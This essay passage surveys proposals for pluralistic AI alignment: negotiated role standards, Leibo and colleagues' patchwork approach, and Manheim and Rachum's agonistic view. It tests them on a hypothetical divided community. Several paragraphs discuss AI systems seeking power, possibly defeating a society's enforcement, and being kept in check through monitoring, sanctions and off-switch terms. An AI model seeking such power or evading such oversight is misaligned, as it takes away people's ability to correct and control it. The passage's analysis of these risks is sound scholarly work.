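In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards negotiated for their roles. They argue that people whose values share no common scale can still accept the same standards, because everyone benefits from them. A court clerk works in a similar way, serving people who want opposite verdicts without adding up their preferences. The clerk accepts both sides' documents, applies the same deadlines and keeps an accurate record.

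In the community, the system could then have one of three roles, none of which includes choosing the rules. As a clerk, it would publish the costs of R, G and S, count the votes and recommend nothing. As a mediator, it could draft a new compromise, but it would have to treat both groups' comments alike and disclose how it used them. As an administrator, it would carry out whatever the members had decided.

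The two groups may find it easier to agree on a role for the system than on a reform. If they can't agree on what a clerk should do, they have no clerk, and both lose the records and the reliable counts. Neither group starts with its favourite outcome, whereas the stability group does in the dispute over S. Agreement becomes harder as the system is given more discretion. For instance, the change group may want it to put reform on the agenda every year, while the stability group may want it to do so every ten years.

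Role standards can also be unjust. In the 1950s, many registrars in the American South who turned Black voters away were doing what local officials expected of them. A system that learned its duties from such an office would have served one group against another while appearing to follow neutral procedures. The paper's answer is that everyone concerned must take part in the negotiation, and the rejected voters would never have accepted those standards. This answer is good in principle, but the people a role treats worst often have the least power to join the negotiation, and requiring everybody to accept a new standard would let the registrars block it.

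### Living with permanent disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the expectation that people would agree under ideal conditions. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They likewise build an account of AI safety on the assumption that disagreement lasts indefinitely.

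The argument's first premise, drawn from experience, is that some disagreements persist even when people have education, information, time to think and freedom from domination. The second is that societies hold together through conventions and institutions instead of shared values. Drivers with different destinations obey the same traffic laws, and a losing party accepts a judge's ruling because it regards the court as legitimate. Sometimes a government compels compliance, as when the US government made states desegregate their schools. The third premise is that people cannot easily tell from inside their own culture which rules are essential and which are arbitrary, because others punish violations of both. Anyone who tries to give an AI the one correct set of values will therefore probably build in local customs by mistake, and may force them on others.

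Leibo and colleagues draw four design principles from this. AI systems should have detailed information about the setting where they are used. Communities should be able to adapt them to their own norms, within limits set by the wider society. The systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. Authority over them should be spread across many overlapping bodies, from individual users to regulators, an arrangement political scientists call polycentric governance. An offensive joke may be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant, even if the same model runs both. A system that behaved the same way in every setting would have to suit the least tolerant one, so it would be bland in all of them.

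Under this approach, the community's system would follow the existing procedure for changing rules, whatever the members thought of the result. It could also help the two groups separate. If 55 people lived under R and 45 under S, everybody would have a 10. If running two sets of rules lowered each person's score by c points, the change group would prefer separation to G if c were below 4, and the stability group if c were below 5. But any loss would make separation worse for the stability group than keeping S for everyone. Some rules, such as one about who may enter a shared building, can't differ from person to person.

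Separation moves some conflicts to the boundary between groups. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Groups also contain dissenters. One critic would not compromise with a community that treated an atrocity as part of its culture. Leibo and colleagues reply that pluralism doesn't mean accepting every practice. Societies can enforce widely held prohibitions, such as those on war crimes, as practical ways to protect coexistence without claiming that they are timeless truths. Someone still has to decide which practices such a prohibition covers, which is easier for the worst cases than for cases like the baker's.

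Another objection is that advanced AI may remove the reason people tolerate one another. At present, nobody can live well without other people's work, so people put up with neighbours whose values they dislike. If a breakdown in the community would leave everyone with 2, both groups have reason to accept G. But if AI systems could farm, build and defend a settlement, and the change group could get 9 by leaving and taking the shared land with it, its members would no longer accept 6. The critic adds that a powerful AI might be able to defeat a whole society's system of enforcement, which a single human usually cannot do.

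Leibo and colleagues anticipate part of this. They expect some people and AI systems to seek power, and they think the main danger is that one person, system or coalition gains so much that nobody can stop it. They would therefore put more effort into monitoring, sanctions and divided authority, and less into removing the desire for power from each system. They also want feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. They describe what a solution would have to achieve, but not how people could sanction a system more capable than the institutions watching it. The patchwork approach is more convincing for current chatbots and assistants, which users and regulators can still correct.

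### Keeping the conflict in human hands

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict is a permanent and necessary part of democracy. In her view, good institutions turn enemies into adversaries who fight by shared rules, rather than trying to bring everyone to agreement. Her theory is called agonistic democracy, from the Greek word for a contest. Manheim and Rachum (2025), who also made the ratchet argument about the gradual loss of old rules, draw on her theory for AI alignment in *12 Angry Agents*, the last of three essays.

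The two researchers first argue that conflicts between values help give life meaning. People become who they are partly by arguing, accepting limits and keeping compromises that require them to give something up. A powerful system that optimises for one measure of what people want will erase whatever the measure leaves out. Even a system that found excellent answers would take over work that people need to do themselves, like a chess program that finishes a player's game for her. So the researchers conclude that AI systems should help people conduct their conflicts rather than resolve those conflicts for them.

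They would give the systems duties instead of goals. A system with the goal of making people happy would have to intervene more and more until everyone was happy, whereas one with a duty not to obstruct people's pursuit of happiness could fulfil it by holding back. It would follow existing norms, stay within an authority that people had publicly granted, and avoid cases where norms conflict instead of inventing a rule to settle them. They also favour reversible steps, such as sunset clauses.

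The community's system would then keep records, enforce the rules of debate and perhaps warn members when an argument was turning into a feud. The members, not the system, would have to find and defend a compromise like G. The two researchers also want broad consensus before anyone changes the system people work within. A majority of 55 to 45 is not a broad consensus, so S would remain in force. The conflict continues, but meanwhile 55 people live under rules they value at 0, and it is harder for them to find meaning in the struggle than for the 45 who are winning it.

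One reader objected that, taken literally, the argument would count against voting, markets and mediation, because they all resolve conflicts efficiently. Manheim answered that he is concerned about solutions that bypass the people involved, and doesn't think conflict is good in itself. By that standard, a vote is acceptable, but a system that predicts the result and skips the vote is not. The Habermas Machine falls in between, because its participants vote but never argue with one another.

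#### Twelve jurors and a plan for empathy

*12 Angry Agents* is more speculative and asks whether conflict among AI systems could teach them empathy. It draws on the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury first votes 11 to 1 to convict a teenager of murdering his father. Witnesses had heard the boy threaten to kill him. When one juror shouts the same threat at another without meaning it, the jurors see that the boy may not have meant it either. They eventually acquit him. Manheim and Rachum argue that the quarrel in the jury room helped the jurors understand the boy because it repeated a quarrel in his life. They compare this to resonance, in which one vibrating guitar string sets off another.

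Manheim and Rachum propose training several agents together by reinforcement learning, so that each learns to predict the others. Whenever an agent's reward falls below a threshold, the designers add random noise to its neural network, with more noise for lower rewards. The agent then performs worse, as a person does with a toothache. Agents that depend on it might learn not to hurt it, although rivals might learn to hurt it on purpose. Manheim and Rachum call this a "wild, wild guess" and report no experiment. They also don't explain how the agents would get from pain to empathy, or how the agents would apply that empathy to real decisions.

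The plan has another problem if the agents represent groups. Suppose an agent speaks for the stability group and its reward falls as R becomes more likely. The noise would then make the agent argue worst when its group had the most to lose. The film is also an imperfect guide to the community's dispute, because the jurors had to judge whether the evidence proved a crime, and better reasoning could settle that. The 100 members may agree on all the evidence and still want different rules.

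#### Whether competition would undo the norms

The reader who answered the ratchet argument by pointing to economic competition raised the same objection to the two researchers' wider vision. Suppose one community insists on settling everything by human debate, while a neighbour of the same size leaves its decisions to AI and grows 3% a year faster. After 24 years the neighbour will be about twice as large and may be attracting the first community's young people, so the debates could die out even if nobody dislikes them.

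The same reader saw only three ways to avoid this. Very powerful AI might not arrive soon, it might arrive slowly enough for regulation to keep pace, or one authority might become strong enough to protect traditional ways of life everywhere. The last would require the concentrated power that conservatives generally fear. Manheim replied that he and Rachum had not claimed existing norms would survive, and that they do not want permanent stasis. They think the powerful AI that companies are now trying to build would be bad, and they want people to consider other futures. This reply narrows their claim but does not answer the objection. Without some control over how fast AI develops, a community that prefers to argue for itself may be unable to keep doing so.

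### Who controls the system

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 notes the criticism that technical work on pluralism can distract from the concentration of power. This criticism applies to all five positions. If a company supplies the community's system and can change it at any time, the system may represent both groups perfectly in March and favour R in April because the company has a new owner. Better methods for learning preferences would not prevent this, and they might make members trust the system more than they should, given the company's control over it.

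People who believe that values would converge can underestimate the danger of concentrated power. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator might well produce an excellent future, because under good conditions he would discover what is truly valuable and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the premise that most people would converge on what is valuable and pursue it. Yudkowsky says that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he concedes that their choice of starting point might change the result and could greatly affect everyone.

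The other approaches also depend on who controls the system. A trade is fair only if the broker doesn't work for one side, and role standards mean little if the owner can rewrite them alone. Leibo and colleagues take the danger of unchecked power most seriously, yet they accept that many local systems could share one general model, whose provider would maintain basic safety limits. The change group and the stability group might then each have an assistant adapted to its own norms, but a single company could alter both assistants.

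Researchers who work on pluralism can reply that their measurements help people challenge those in control. For example, the finding that 21 language models leaned towards social change gives the stability group evidence for a complaint. Shared control wouldn't settle the dispute, because the 100 members would still be split 55 to 45 over what a jointly owned system should do. But a complaint only helps if someone has to answer it. Before the members decide how the system should treat their disagreement, they could specify in its contract who may change its instructions, how members will learn of changes, and who can switch it off. Both groups have reason to want such terms, since neither knows which side a future owner would take.
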